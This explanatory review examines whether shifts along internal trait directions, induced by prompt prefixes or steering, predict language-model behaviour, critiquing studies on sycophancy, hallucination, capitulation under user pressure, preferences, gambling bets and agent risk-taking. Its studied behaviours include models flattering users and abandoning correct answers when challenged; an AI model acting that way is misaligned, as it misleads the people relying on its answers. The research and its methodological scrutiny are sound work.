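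Some of the prompts may have lowered the score on the sycophancy test by favouring an answer label rather than by making the model less sycophantic. The sycophantic answer often had the label "(A)", and some of the prompts contained the other label, as in "apol al al b". Language models tend to repeat tokens that have already appeared, so a stray "b" makes the answer "(B)" more likely regardless of its content. If the examples used to derive v had the same imbalance, v may partly represent the letter. The shift would then predict the score on this test even if it had little to do with sycophancy. Retesting the same prompts with randomly swapped labels would show how much of the effect remains.

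The sycophancy figures near 50% are ambiguous for a related reason. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as ideal because a model at that level neither favours nor opposes the user's view. But guessing also gives 50%, and they describe the results of their second method as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The model may therefore be ignoring the question, which would be little improvement on sycophancy.

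### How much does the direction matter?

Saini and colleagues conclude from the random-direction control that a meaningful direction is essential. The sycophancy results support this conclusion well, since the random searches changed the error rate by about 1 point on average and the trait searches changed it by 26. On myopia, the averages were about 4 points for the random searches and 19 for the trait searches.

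For hallucination, however, searching along a random direction changed behaviour more than searching along the trait direction. Prompts found with a random direction raised the error rate by 18 points on average, while those found with the trait direction lowered it by 6. These results appear in the same table as the evidence for the opposite conclusion. The trait direction is clearly better for reducing errors, but a large change without it counts against the claim that behaviour responds specifically to that direction. The random-direction prompts may have raised the error rate simply because eight odd tokens make a small model worse at choosing true answers.

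The paper also gives only one random-direction figure for each model and test, so readers can't tell how much results vary between random directions. The researchers used held-out validation data both to choose among the finished prompts and to report results. If the questions were the same, the reported improvements are somewhat too large. The random-direction prompts may not have had the same advantage, because picking the best of many candidates would rarely leave Gemma with an error rate as high as 84.7%.

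Steering offers cleaner evidence because it adds a vector without adding any words. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared fitted directions with three kinds of control at 109 settings. The fitted directions moved behaviour the intended way by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.001 for control directions of the same length. Directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels also stayed near zero, as did directions chosen to disrupt unrelated output equally. However, the fitted direction did better than nearly all of its 20 equal-length controls in only 72.5% of the settings. Together with Gemma's lack of response to random steering, these results make it unlikely that any vector of the same size would have the same effect. The hallucination results suggest that this can't be assumed for shifts caused by text.

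Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), connected steering and text more directly. Akar added a "reply in German" vector to a model's state at the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer, and recorded the resulting activations at four layers. Akar then searched for 20 tokens that would produce the same activations without steering. These tokens came after the English prompt, not before it, but the same logic applies to a prefix.

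Akar ran a separate search for each of 30 prompts, and the added text made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 87% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 97% of the time. Steering Gemma directly at those tokens had given 90%, so the text recovered nearly all of the effect. Searching instead for text that raised the probability of a fixed German opening sentence gave 37% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen, though Akar tried only one such sentence. When the search targeted a cosine with the vector instead of the full activations, Gemma answered in German at most 53% of the time. Most prefix studies measure only a cosine or a projection, so they may miss other parts of the model's state that contribute to the behaviour.

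However, a closer match to the target activations did not always produce more German. Akar also searched for a single text that would work on many prompts. In Gemma, the resulting text worked on 73% of new prompts. When another model rewrote the text into fluent language partway through the search, the success rate rose to 97%, although the final distance from the target activations was about the same. The fluent version may have stated the request more plainly.

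### Forecasting a chatbot from its system prompt

If the link held in general, people could check a chatbot's character before talking to it. Karny and colleagues built an interface for this purpose. It projected the last token of the system prompt (the standing instruction that sets up a chatbot) onto each trait direction and charted the results. The researchers asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. Only some of them saw the chart before a ten-minute conversation with the chatbot.

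People's predictions differed systematically from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the scores came from the projection, which they had validated only against the wording of system prompts and not against a chatbot's replies, so people whose predictions differed from the scores may have been right about the chatbot.

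The scores have other weaknesses. Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best fit on the same prompts they used for validation, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. They also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer prompts with equivalent content. A later study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), used 100 system prompts per trait, up from 25 in the earlier study, and kept every prompt to three sentences, but it still checked the scores against the intended level of the trait.

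Seeing the chart did not lead people to revise their prompts more often or design different chatbots, but it was associated with more trust in the chatbot (5.6 compared with 5.1 on a seven-point scale). This added trust is a reason to test such forecasts properly before offering them to the public. Karny and colleagues saved the conversations, so raters could score the replies for each trait and check how well the chart predicted those scores.

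### Why these cases may succeed

The preference study's direction has the advantage of coming from behaviour, because Gilg and colleagues trained the probe to predict choices and then tested it on more choices. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, similarly built trait directions from a model's own judged answers, much as Karny and colleagues had. But it did so only for traits on which enough pairs of answers differed by at least 50 points out of 100. A direction made from texts that someone else wrote, like Steering Arena's, has no such connection to what the model does.

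The shift also tracks behaviour better when the outcome is close to what the direction encodes, as when a probe trained on the model's choice of task is tested on that choice. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect weakens as the outcome gets further from what the direction encodes. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B along directions for ten human values, such as benevolence, power and security. Steering along directions from prompted answers raised the score for the value by an average of 2.2 points on a standard questionnaire with a six-point scale, or 44% of the range. When the model answered the same items in its own words and another model rated the text from 0 to 10, the increase was 1.0, or about 10% of the range. The drop is large, although the scales are not strictly comparable and the researchers had tuned the steering on the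 questionnaire.

Their study mainly compared the values a model shows by default with those it shows when prompted to. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". For every value, they took a difference of means within each set of answers to get a default direction and a prompted direction. The two directions for the same value overlapped at every layer, and steering with either made the model express the value.

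The default and prompted directions were not interchangeable, though. Han and colleagues removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. On the English questionnaire, the default direction's effect then fell from 1.86 points to 0.23, and the prompted direction's effect fell from 2.44 to 1.31. The prompted direction therefore contained something effective that the default direction lacked.

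Much of that extra part was the same whichever value the prompt named. The differences between the prompted and default directions had an average cosine of 0.48 across the ten values, compared with typical values within about 0.02 of zero for unrelated directions in that model. Steering along the average difference also made models better at following an unrelated instruction to mark a person's gender correctly in a translation, but it did not help with formatting tasks that the models couldn't already do. Han and colleagues conclude that this shared component represents compliance with the prompt.

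This may be why explicit instructions give such good results. "You adore cheese" both describes a preference and tells the model to act on it, so the state can move towards both the preference and compliance. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence that their direction is not just compliance, since steering could make the sadist persona choose helpful tasks against its own instructions. But that evidence comes from steering along the direction, so it doesn't show what the prefixes do. A sentence such as "Every person deserves care" gives no order, so it could produce the same shift along a kindness direction without the change that makes the model act on it.

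## Where has a clear shift failed to move behaviour, and why?

Gamblers who are losing tend to bet more while the loss is still open, because a win could wipe it out, and less once they have settled up. Economists call this the realisation effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett tested whether language models bet this way, and whether a model's internal representation of the difference between open and settled outcomes affects its bets. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, did represent the difference, but larger shifts along that representation did not go with larger changes in the bets, and steering along it left the typical bet unchanged.

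### Open and settled losses

Walsh and Barkett first measured behaviour alone, collecting about 54,000 answers from 25 models to prompts that described an earlier gain or loss. Each answer gave a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a rating from 1 to 5 of appetite for slot-machine risk. The descriptions clearly affected the answers, but the pattern differed from that seen in people. For example, wagers rose with the size of a settled loss, whereas people become more cautious.

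They then computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma, using 756 pairs of prompts in which the same kind of outcome was either still open ("on paper") or settled ("realised"). On 756 new pairs, the realised version had the higher projection 91% of the time. On the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment, this fell to 81%, and the average gap in projection was a third as large (137 compared with 413). The direction therefore separated the two versions fairly well, though less clearly in the prompts that tested behaviour.

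The projection did not significantly predict the bets once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject of the prompt, the size of the outcome, whether it was a gain or a loss, whether it was realised, and where the prompt came from. Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84.44 francs larger before these controls (p < 0.00001) and 5.21 francs larger after them (p = 0.776).

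Controlling for whether the outcome was realised may be too strict, since this is what should move the projection. A comparison within pairs avoids this problem. For each pair, the researchers compared the change in projection from the open version to the realised one with the change in the answer. The correlation was 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for the risk rating. With 324 pairs at most, the 95% confidence interval around 0.072 runs from about −0.04 to at least 0.18, which is compatible with a weak link but not a strong one.

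### How pooling creates a link

A link between projection and behaviour can appear across prompts but vanish within pairs, because different prompts vary in many ways at once. Suppose investment prompts happen to have higher projections than casino prompts, and models also stake more money on investments. Four imaginary pairs illustrate the effect.

| Pair | Open: projection, wager | Realised: projection, wager | Change in projection | Change in wager |
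|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino 1 | 1, 100 | 2, 110 | +1 | +10 |
| Casino 2 | 2, 110 | 5, 100 | +3 | −10 |
| Investment 1 | 6, 410 | 7, 400 | +1 | −10 |
| Investment 2 | 7, 400 | 10, 410 | +3 | +10 |

Projection and wager have a correlation of 0.86 across the eight pooled prompts, but this reflects only the difference between casinos and investments. Realising the outcome doesn't change the average wager, and the correlation between the change in projection and the change in wager is exactly zero. Walsh and Barkett added all their controls at once, so their analysis doesn't show which difference between prompts produced the 84 francs.

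The same mistake is easy to make with prefixes. If a researcher correlates projections with answers across many different prompts, but doesn't subtract the values each prompt gives without a prefix, the correlation may only reflect differences between the prompts.

### Steering the bets

Walsh and Barkett also steered Gemma on 648 prompts by adding the direction at the final token. Positive strengths push the model towards "realised" and negative ones towards "on paper". At each strength, they excluded roughly a quarter of the prompts because an answer was unusable.

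| Strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change in both the wager and the risk rating was zero at every steering strength, although a median of zero can hide effects too small to change most answers. The average wager rose slightly whichever direction the researchers steered, so the rise can't reflect realisation. The risk rating drifted downwards as steering towards "realised" got stronger, which is how people respond to a settled loss. The drift was under 0.2 points on a five-point scale and can't be told from noise without confidence intervals, but it weakens the argument that steering in opposite directions never had opposite effects.

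### Giving in under pressure

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied models giving up correct answers because the user objects, a behaviour that is easier to count. They put 568 trivia questions to eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). After each answer they objected in one of four ways, such as expressing simple doubt or citing an expert. A "flip" means the model first answered correctly, then committed to a wrong answer.

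For questions that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation before the model held firm from the average before it flipped. They judged the resulting direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a higher projection onto it than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5, and they decided in advance that a usable direction needed at least 0.70. The direction met this threshold in all three models with at least 7 billion parameters and in none of the five smaller ones.

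In three models they then removed the direction at every layer and asked new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the best direction prevented about a quarter of the flips, and removing the other two had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's quality predicts whether the model relies on it. The comparison between Llama-8B and Qwen-7B supports this, because Llama's interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points. Qwen-1.5B's interval includes a fall of that size, so the weakest direction may matter as much as the strongest. A fourth test, on a 14-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.720, would have helped, but Aamir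 and Bin Adil postponed it to save money.

Statistical significance is a poor guide here. In Qwen-1.5B, the direction did better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, and a less careful researcher might have reported that as the discovery of a capitulation feature. Even in Qwen-7B, removing the direction left three quarters of the flips.

### The information is present but unused

A model may hold information that it doesn't use to produce its answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this point to work from 2019 and 2021. In the 2021 study, researchers deleted the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the model performed. The probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on that information.

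Models may carry such information because training rewards them for predicting all kinds of text. Representing whether a loss is settled may help a model word the next sentence without affecting which number it chooses. Walsh and Barkett favour this kind of explanation, and suspect that default amounts and figures already in the prompt largely determine the wager.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested Qwen 3.5-35B as an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. One probe predicted the model's tendency to use tools, and another predicted its tendency to take risks. Both probes read the same layer and explained almost the same share of the variation in their labels (79.2% and 79.5%), and their directions were nearly at right angles. Steering towards tool use raised the average number of actions per task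 from 0.30 to 4.00 at the highest strength, but steering towards risk produced no clear increase at any strength.

Steering along Yap's risk direction sharply reduced requests for help, often because the agent stopped using tools altogether, but it did not produce bolder behaviour. Yap therefore goes too far in calling the direction causally inert. With 50 tasks per condition, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

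In another experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then compared the activations at each token of the sentence with a vector for that word, using other unrelated words as a baseline. All nine production models tested represented the word more strongly than the baseline. In all nine, the representation was weaker when the instruction was not to think about the word, but in most it still exceeded the baseline.

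In Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), the word's representation had faded to the baseline by the final layer, where the model picks the next token. In the older Claude 3 models it was still present there, as if the word were close to being written. When the prompt mentioned the word in a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" instead of giving an instruction, the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent.

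In Lindsey's experiment, the middle layers of Opus 4.1 showed a clear shift towards aquariums, but the text didn't mention them. A prefix about kindness could similarly make the model represent kindness without changing its answers. But Lindsey's instruction fixed the sentence the model had to write, which left the text almost no room to change. The experiment shows that a representation can stay internal when the task calls for other words, but it doesn't show that the same would happen with an open question.

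### The layer is wrong

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions at each layer, steered at each layer in turn, and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the resulting text.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe worked best at the last of the 28 layers. Adding a joy direction there raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. The increase was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.55 when the direction was added at four earlier layers together. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold difference between the largest and smallest of these increases, but that compares four layers with one. Moving from the last layer to layer 18 accounts for about a sevenfold difference.

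Their explanation is that steering at the last layers comes too late. By about layer 23, the word for the emotion had already jumped from a low rank to near the top of the candidates for the next token. The emotion is then easiest for a probe to read, but little computation is left for steering to influence. The best layer for reading came 7 layers after the best layer for steering in Qwen and 10 layers after in Phi-4. The preference-vector study found the same order in Gemma-3-27B.

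The third model, MiniCPM, does not fit this explanation, because its probe worked best at layer 10 and steering worked best at layer 19, so the reading layer was not too late. However, steering MiniCPM towards joy barely worked even at four layers at once (+0.02), so its best steering layer is uncertain.

Steering can also fail at a layer that is too early, where the information is not yet in a form that the rest of the model can turn into an answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) examined simple completions such as "Paris is the capital of". It applied the model's final step, which converts activations into words, to the activations of earlier layers to see which words they would produce. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network helped recover the right word in over 70% of cases for every type of question, but the final step alone never recovered it.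 Steering had an effect at layer 22 but not at layer 15.

Across 24 sets of concepts and five models, this readout predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because Billa measured both the readout and the steering by the probability of particular words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes exceptions in which steering succeeded on a task although the model's final step could not read the relevant information at all.

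Even at a suitable depth, the effect of steering a single layer may not last. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer changed probe readings at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers made the change persist to the output.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found that shifts faded similarly in speech recognisers. They hoped to reduce transcription errors for poorly served groups by moving the model's representations of their recordings towards those of a better-served group. In Wav2Vec2, they pushed representations of men's recordings towards the female side of a probe. At the next layer, the share that the probe classed as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the last layer it was 40.56%, close to the 39.67% without steering. Wav2Vec2 got 36.88% of words wrong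 with steering and 36.76% without it.

But the best layers for probing and steering are sometimes close together. When Bourrel and colleagues steered HuBERT, another recogniser, along an age direction, the layers where a probe read age well tended to be those where steering reduced errors most (rank correlation 0.64). The best layer for probing and the best for steering were adjacent (13 and 12). For speaker sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004 and the best layers were 9 and 23. Probe accuracy can therefore narrow the search for a steering layer in some models, but researchers can't know in advance which ones.

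The effect of adding a direction also depends on which tokens it is added to. Yap's strongest direction, for acting without asking, raised the number of actions by 1.01 standard deviations when added throughout. Adding it only while the model wrote its response had no significant effect. Whether the model acts or asks seems to be determined while it processes the prompt.

Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and only at the final token, and either choice could explain why steering failed. Neither explains the missing correlation within pairs as easily, because that test involves no steering. It measures whether natural differences at layer 18 correlate with differences in the bets. If the model later used the information, some correlation should appear regardless of where steering works best.

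### The direction tracks a correlate

A direction can separate two sets of texts by tracking a property that only correlates with the intended one. Walsh and Barkett's training pairs covered reimbursements, budgets and academic results as well as gambling. They acknowledge that their direction may represent a broad contrast between finished and unfinished business, which may not be the distinction that matters to a gambler.

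The capitulation study has a related weakness. It used each type of objection only once per question, so when the model gave in on a question once and held firm another time, the two objections were always of different types. The direction could therefore partly reflect the wording of the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by computing a separate direction for each type of objection. In Qwen-7B, the pairwise cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, so the directions share something beyond the wording, but some pairs share very little.

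Even with perfectly chosen examples, the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one number in the activation equals the text's kindness plus its emotional intensity, and a second number equals the intensity alone. Kind and unkind texts differ on average only in the first number, so the difference of means is (1, 0). A probe reads kindness better by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels the intensity, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding the probe's direction to an activation raises the first number, as intended, but also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with kindness.

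Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three models. Between the difference of means Δμ and the direction that best separates the classes lies a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction makes full use of this variation to cancel noise, as the probe in the example does. When λ is very large, the variation has almost no effect and the direction is close to the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that none would do better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading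 was, in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

This may have hurt Yap's risk direction, which came from a probe. It can't explain the failure in Walsh and Barkett's gambling study, which used a difference of means instead.

A direction may also track something the model uses for too many purposes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical questions and found that 88% of the signal separating the two kinds of case was shared with the model's ordinary work on the task. Erasing it reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Across cases, the probe's confidence was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

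The angle between two directions also reveals little about how steering along one affects the other's behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports 1,176 tests of steering along the direction for one behaviour, such as sycophancy, and measuring another, such as refusal. The cosine between the two directions gave some indication of whether the second behaviour would rise or fall (rank correlation 0.29), but the size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the change (0.04).

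### One direction is too simple a summary

A prefix changes thousands of numbers, and a projection reduces that change to a single number. Cheng and Kriegeskorte examined how much this kind of simplification loses. They gave a model the same texts or images under two instructions and looked for a single rule that would convert its activations under the first into its activations under the second. For stories, the first instruction might be "What topic is this text about?" and the second "What emotion does this text express?"

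They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before. The simplest adds the same vector b to every activation x:

f(x) = x + b

This is what ordinary steering does. The second kind can also rotate or reflect the whole set of activations and make it uniformly larger or smaller. The third can stretch it by different amounts along different axes. The fourth, an affine map, can mix the numbers in any linear combination:

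f(x) = b + (x − a)M

Here a is a fixed vector and M is a matrix. The fifth kind is a small neural network, which can also transform the space nonlinearly.

Adding the same vector b to the activations x₁ and x₂ for two stories cannot change the difference between them, since (x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂. Suppose that the first number in an activation represents a story's topic, the second represents its emotion, and the model's answer depends on the first. Adding the same vector to every story's activation changes all the answers together, but they still vary with the topic. Swapping the two numbers makes the answers vary with the emotion, as the second instruction requires.

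Cheng and Kriegeskorte then swapped the converted activations into the model for stories and images held out from fitting, and checked whether the output answered the second question. Adding a vector accounted for the largest share of the change in activations and moved the answers substantially towards the second instruction, but each more flexible rule moved the answers further. The affine map was the first to come close to restoring how the stories are grouped under the second instruction, and the neural network added comparatively little.

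The part of the change that a constant shift misses is therefore smaller, but it affects behaviour more than its size suggests. Prefix studies usually record even less than the constant shift, because a projection keeps only the number b·d.

How much this matters should depend on the behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably switched the language in which several models wrote. Language is a favourable case because the same change suits every prompt. Kindness, by contrast, may mean lending money to a neighbour who has lost a job but refusing a friend who gambles, so a model has to combine it with the details of each prompt. A constant shift can't do that, although later layers might.

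Cheng and Kriegeskorte instructed the models to do a different task, which probably reorganises activations more than a sentence about values does. A constant shift may therefore summarise the effect of milder prefixes, such as a sentence about values, better than it summarised the effects in their experiments.

### Bad tools and small models

These failures may show only that the researchers had a poor direction or a weak model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows how to account for this possibility. It set out to test whether information that could be read from a model's reasoning controlled its final answer. It first checked whether its steering could change an answer at all, by pushing directly towards a different one. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper declared the test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion.

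Walsh and Barkett ran a similar check, with a less clear result. They had Gemma classify each scenario as realised or on paper. Steering towards "realised" raised the share it classified as realised from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. The direction therefore had only a small effect on the judgement most closely related to it, and even this effect is uncertain because some of the prompts repeated an instruction. Since the steering was so weak, the unchanged wagers are poor evidence that the distinction between realised and on paper plays no role in them.

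Model size may also matter. Gemma 3 4B is within the size range where Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable capitulation direction. But directions can fail in larger models too. Yap's risk direction failed in a 35-billion-parameter model, and the preference direction that controlled choices in Gemma-3-27B hardly moved them in Qwen-3.5-122B.

The data used to learn a direction probably matters more than how accurately the direction separates examples. Walsh and Barkett's direction ranked 81% of the betting pairs correctly, similar to the 0.778 that was enough in Qwen-7B. But they learned it from the content of the prompts, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil learned theirs from cases in which the model itself gave in or held firm.

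A simpler explanation may be that Gemma's bets don't depend on whether a loss is settled, so there was no change in behaviour for the shift to predict. The evidence that bets respond to earlier gains and losses comes from 25 models pooled together, so it doesn't show how Gemma in particular bets. Without steering, Gemma classified the scenarios correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

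## What shape should the relation between shift and behaviour have?

A shift is sometimes too small to change behaviour, which could explain why the steered wagers in *Representation Without Control* stayed the same. A prefix can push every choice by the same amount inside the model and still change some answers often and others hardly ever. But the same explanation could be given for any result that fails to show a link, so it is useful only with a specific prediction of how behaviour should change with the size of the shift.

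### From margin to probability

Suppose a model has to answer "give" or "keep". The difference between its raw scores for the two words is the logit margin, L. If there are no other answers, the probability of "give" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This is the logistic function that turns a probe's score into a probability. The margin is the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the two answers are equally likely when the margin is zero.

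Suppose a prefix adds 0.2 to the margin. If the margin starts at 0, the probability of "give" rises from 0.500 to 0.550. If it starts at 3, the probability rises from 0.953 to 0.961. The second increase is only a sixth as large as the first because the curve flattens as it approaches 1.

This makes a big difference to the size of an experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, a researcher needs approximately

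n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers with the prefix and as many without it. That is about 1,600 per condition for the change from 0.500 and about 9,500 for the change from 0.953. With only 200 answers per condition, the chances of detecting them would be about 17% and 7%.

Many experiments take the model's most probable answer instead of sampling. That answer switches only if the margin crosses zero. Moving from −0.1 to +0.1 switches it, although the probability changes only from 0.475 to 0.525. Moving from 3 to 3.2, or even from 3 to 0.2, does not.

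The curve across a set of prompts therefore depends on where their margins start. If the margins are spread evenly between −5 and 5, each extra 0.2 of shift switches another 2% of the answers, and the curve looks like a straight line. If no margin starts within 1 of zero, no answers switch until the shift reaches 1, so an apparent threshold may come from the choice of prompts rather than from the model.

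### Seventeen or fifteen

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, produced both outcomes with nearly the same edit. They asked Qwen3-4B for a whole number from 1 to 30, so that no answer in the range was wrong, and increased a single internal value just before the model answered. The experiment shows clearly how a margin relates to an answer, although the edit did not use a value direction.

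When the prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", the edit changed the model's answer from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, so the answer depended on the second digit, where the margin of 7 over 5 fell from 0.390 to −0.030. With a differently worded request, an edit 5% stronger lowered the margin from 10.931 to 10.571, and the model still answered 17. The odds of 5 against 7 rose from about 1.8 to 2.6 in 100,000, a change that would almost never show up in ordinary sampling.

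Huang and Liu also varied the strength of the edit in the sensitive prompt. The margin fell gradually, but the answer stayed at 17 up to 87.5% of full strength and was 15 at 100%. A plot of the answers alone would therefore show a sharp threshold that doesn't appear in the margin.

Huang and Liu picked this prompt because it gave the only switch in favoured number in 199 tested conditions. Yet at this strength the edit reduced the lead of 17 over 15 in all 18 prompts, by 0.284 on average. In the other prompts, the two numbers started at least 3.0 apart, too far for this edit to change which one was favoured. A count of changed answers would therefore miss the edit's effect on all but one prompt.

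Near a tie, even a good forecast can miss a change in the top answer. Huang and Liu estimated the effect on the sensitive prompt from the typical response of the other 17 prompts. This removed 89% of the error that comes from assuming no change, but the forecast still put the answer 17 ahead of 15 by 0.110. When there are more than two possible answers, the margin that matters is the one over the strongest rival. The edit raised the odds of 17 against 23 but lowered the probability of 17 from 0.596 to 0.492, because 15 gained more.

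### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues built a formula for the whole curve. They asked models whether a given statement was something they would say, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a persona, such as someone interested in science. They could raise that probability by including N earlier questions in the prompt, answered as the persona would answer them, and by steering the model along the persona's direction with strength m.

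Let c be the hypothesis that the persona applies, c′ the hypothesis that it doesn't, and x the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule, in logarithms, is

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the model's leaning before it reads any examples, and the last is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as changing the leaning. If the log odds rise linearly along the persona's direction, steering with strength m adds a·m to them, where a is the amount added by one unit of steering. The first term then becomes a·m + b, where b is the leaning without steering.

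If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. In practice, later examples add less. Suppose that the nth example adds A·n^(−α), where A is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly examples lose their force. (In earlier formulas, α was the steering strength.) Adding up N of these gives approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1 − α). Writing γ for A/(1 − α), the full formula is

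log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The logistic function then turns the log odds into a probability. With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, one unit of steering has the following effects.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with m = 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 100 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

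Steering adds 2 to the log odds in every row. A researcher who tested only the prompt with no examples, or only the one with 100, might conclude that steering has little effect.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the tipping point, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the likelier one:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values, this is 36 examples without steering and 16 with m = 1. In the main tests, the predicted tipping points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. For personas the model already favoured, such as an interest in science or music, the predicted probabilities correlated with held-out ones at 0.87, compared with 0.98 in the main tests. Those personas start with probabilities closer to the maximum, which may leave less variation to predict.

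These correlations are stronger evidence that the relation is S-shaped than that the formula can forecast behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to averages over many prompts. They held out steering strengths rather than personas, so their formula interpolated between strengths they had already tested. The formula also has no term for a prefix without worked examples, although such a prefix might act like a small amount of steering if it shifts the projection.

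### Traits with no room to rise

The simplest reason for a flat curve is a ceiling, where the behaviour is already near its maximum. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for ceilings in 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the model's own answers, steered the model with it at five strengths, and had gpt-oss-20b rate the trait in the new answers from 0 to 100. They classed a trait as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at full strength, and as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points.

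| Kind of trait | Number | Natural in Qwen | Average gain in Qwen | Natural in gpt-oss | Average gain in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 | 3.8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Teaching children | 8 | 6 | 8.1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Talking to patients | 17 | 6 | 18.4 | 6 | 11.6 |
| General style and character | 19 | 3 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |

Traits such as being resourceful or goal-oriented were already strong and barely changed. Exaggeration, which both models avoid by default, was the most steerable trait in each. The pattern held when the researchers moved the cutoffs by five points.

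The ceiling may not fully explain the small gains. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, but one that starts at 75 could gain 25, so a gain of 3 would need another explanation. The direction might have nothing to do with the behaviour. Steering downwards would help distinguish these explanations, because a trait at its ceiling has room to fall. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer downwards, and had no random directions for comparison.

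*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), which steered a model's captions for ambiguous pictures, shows that testing only one direction can make a working method look ineffective. The model already described the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck 91.7% of the time, and steering towards "duck" changed nothing. Steering towards "rabbit" produced rabbit captions 33.3% of the time, and the text stayed fluent.

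### Pushing the other way

Equal and opposite shifts rarely have equal and opposite effects. The logistic curve causes part of this asymmetry. If the probability starts at 0.953, raising the margin by 1 adds 2.9 percentage points, while lowering it by 1 removes 7.2. Comparing log odds instead of probabilities removes this part of the asymmetry.

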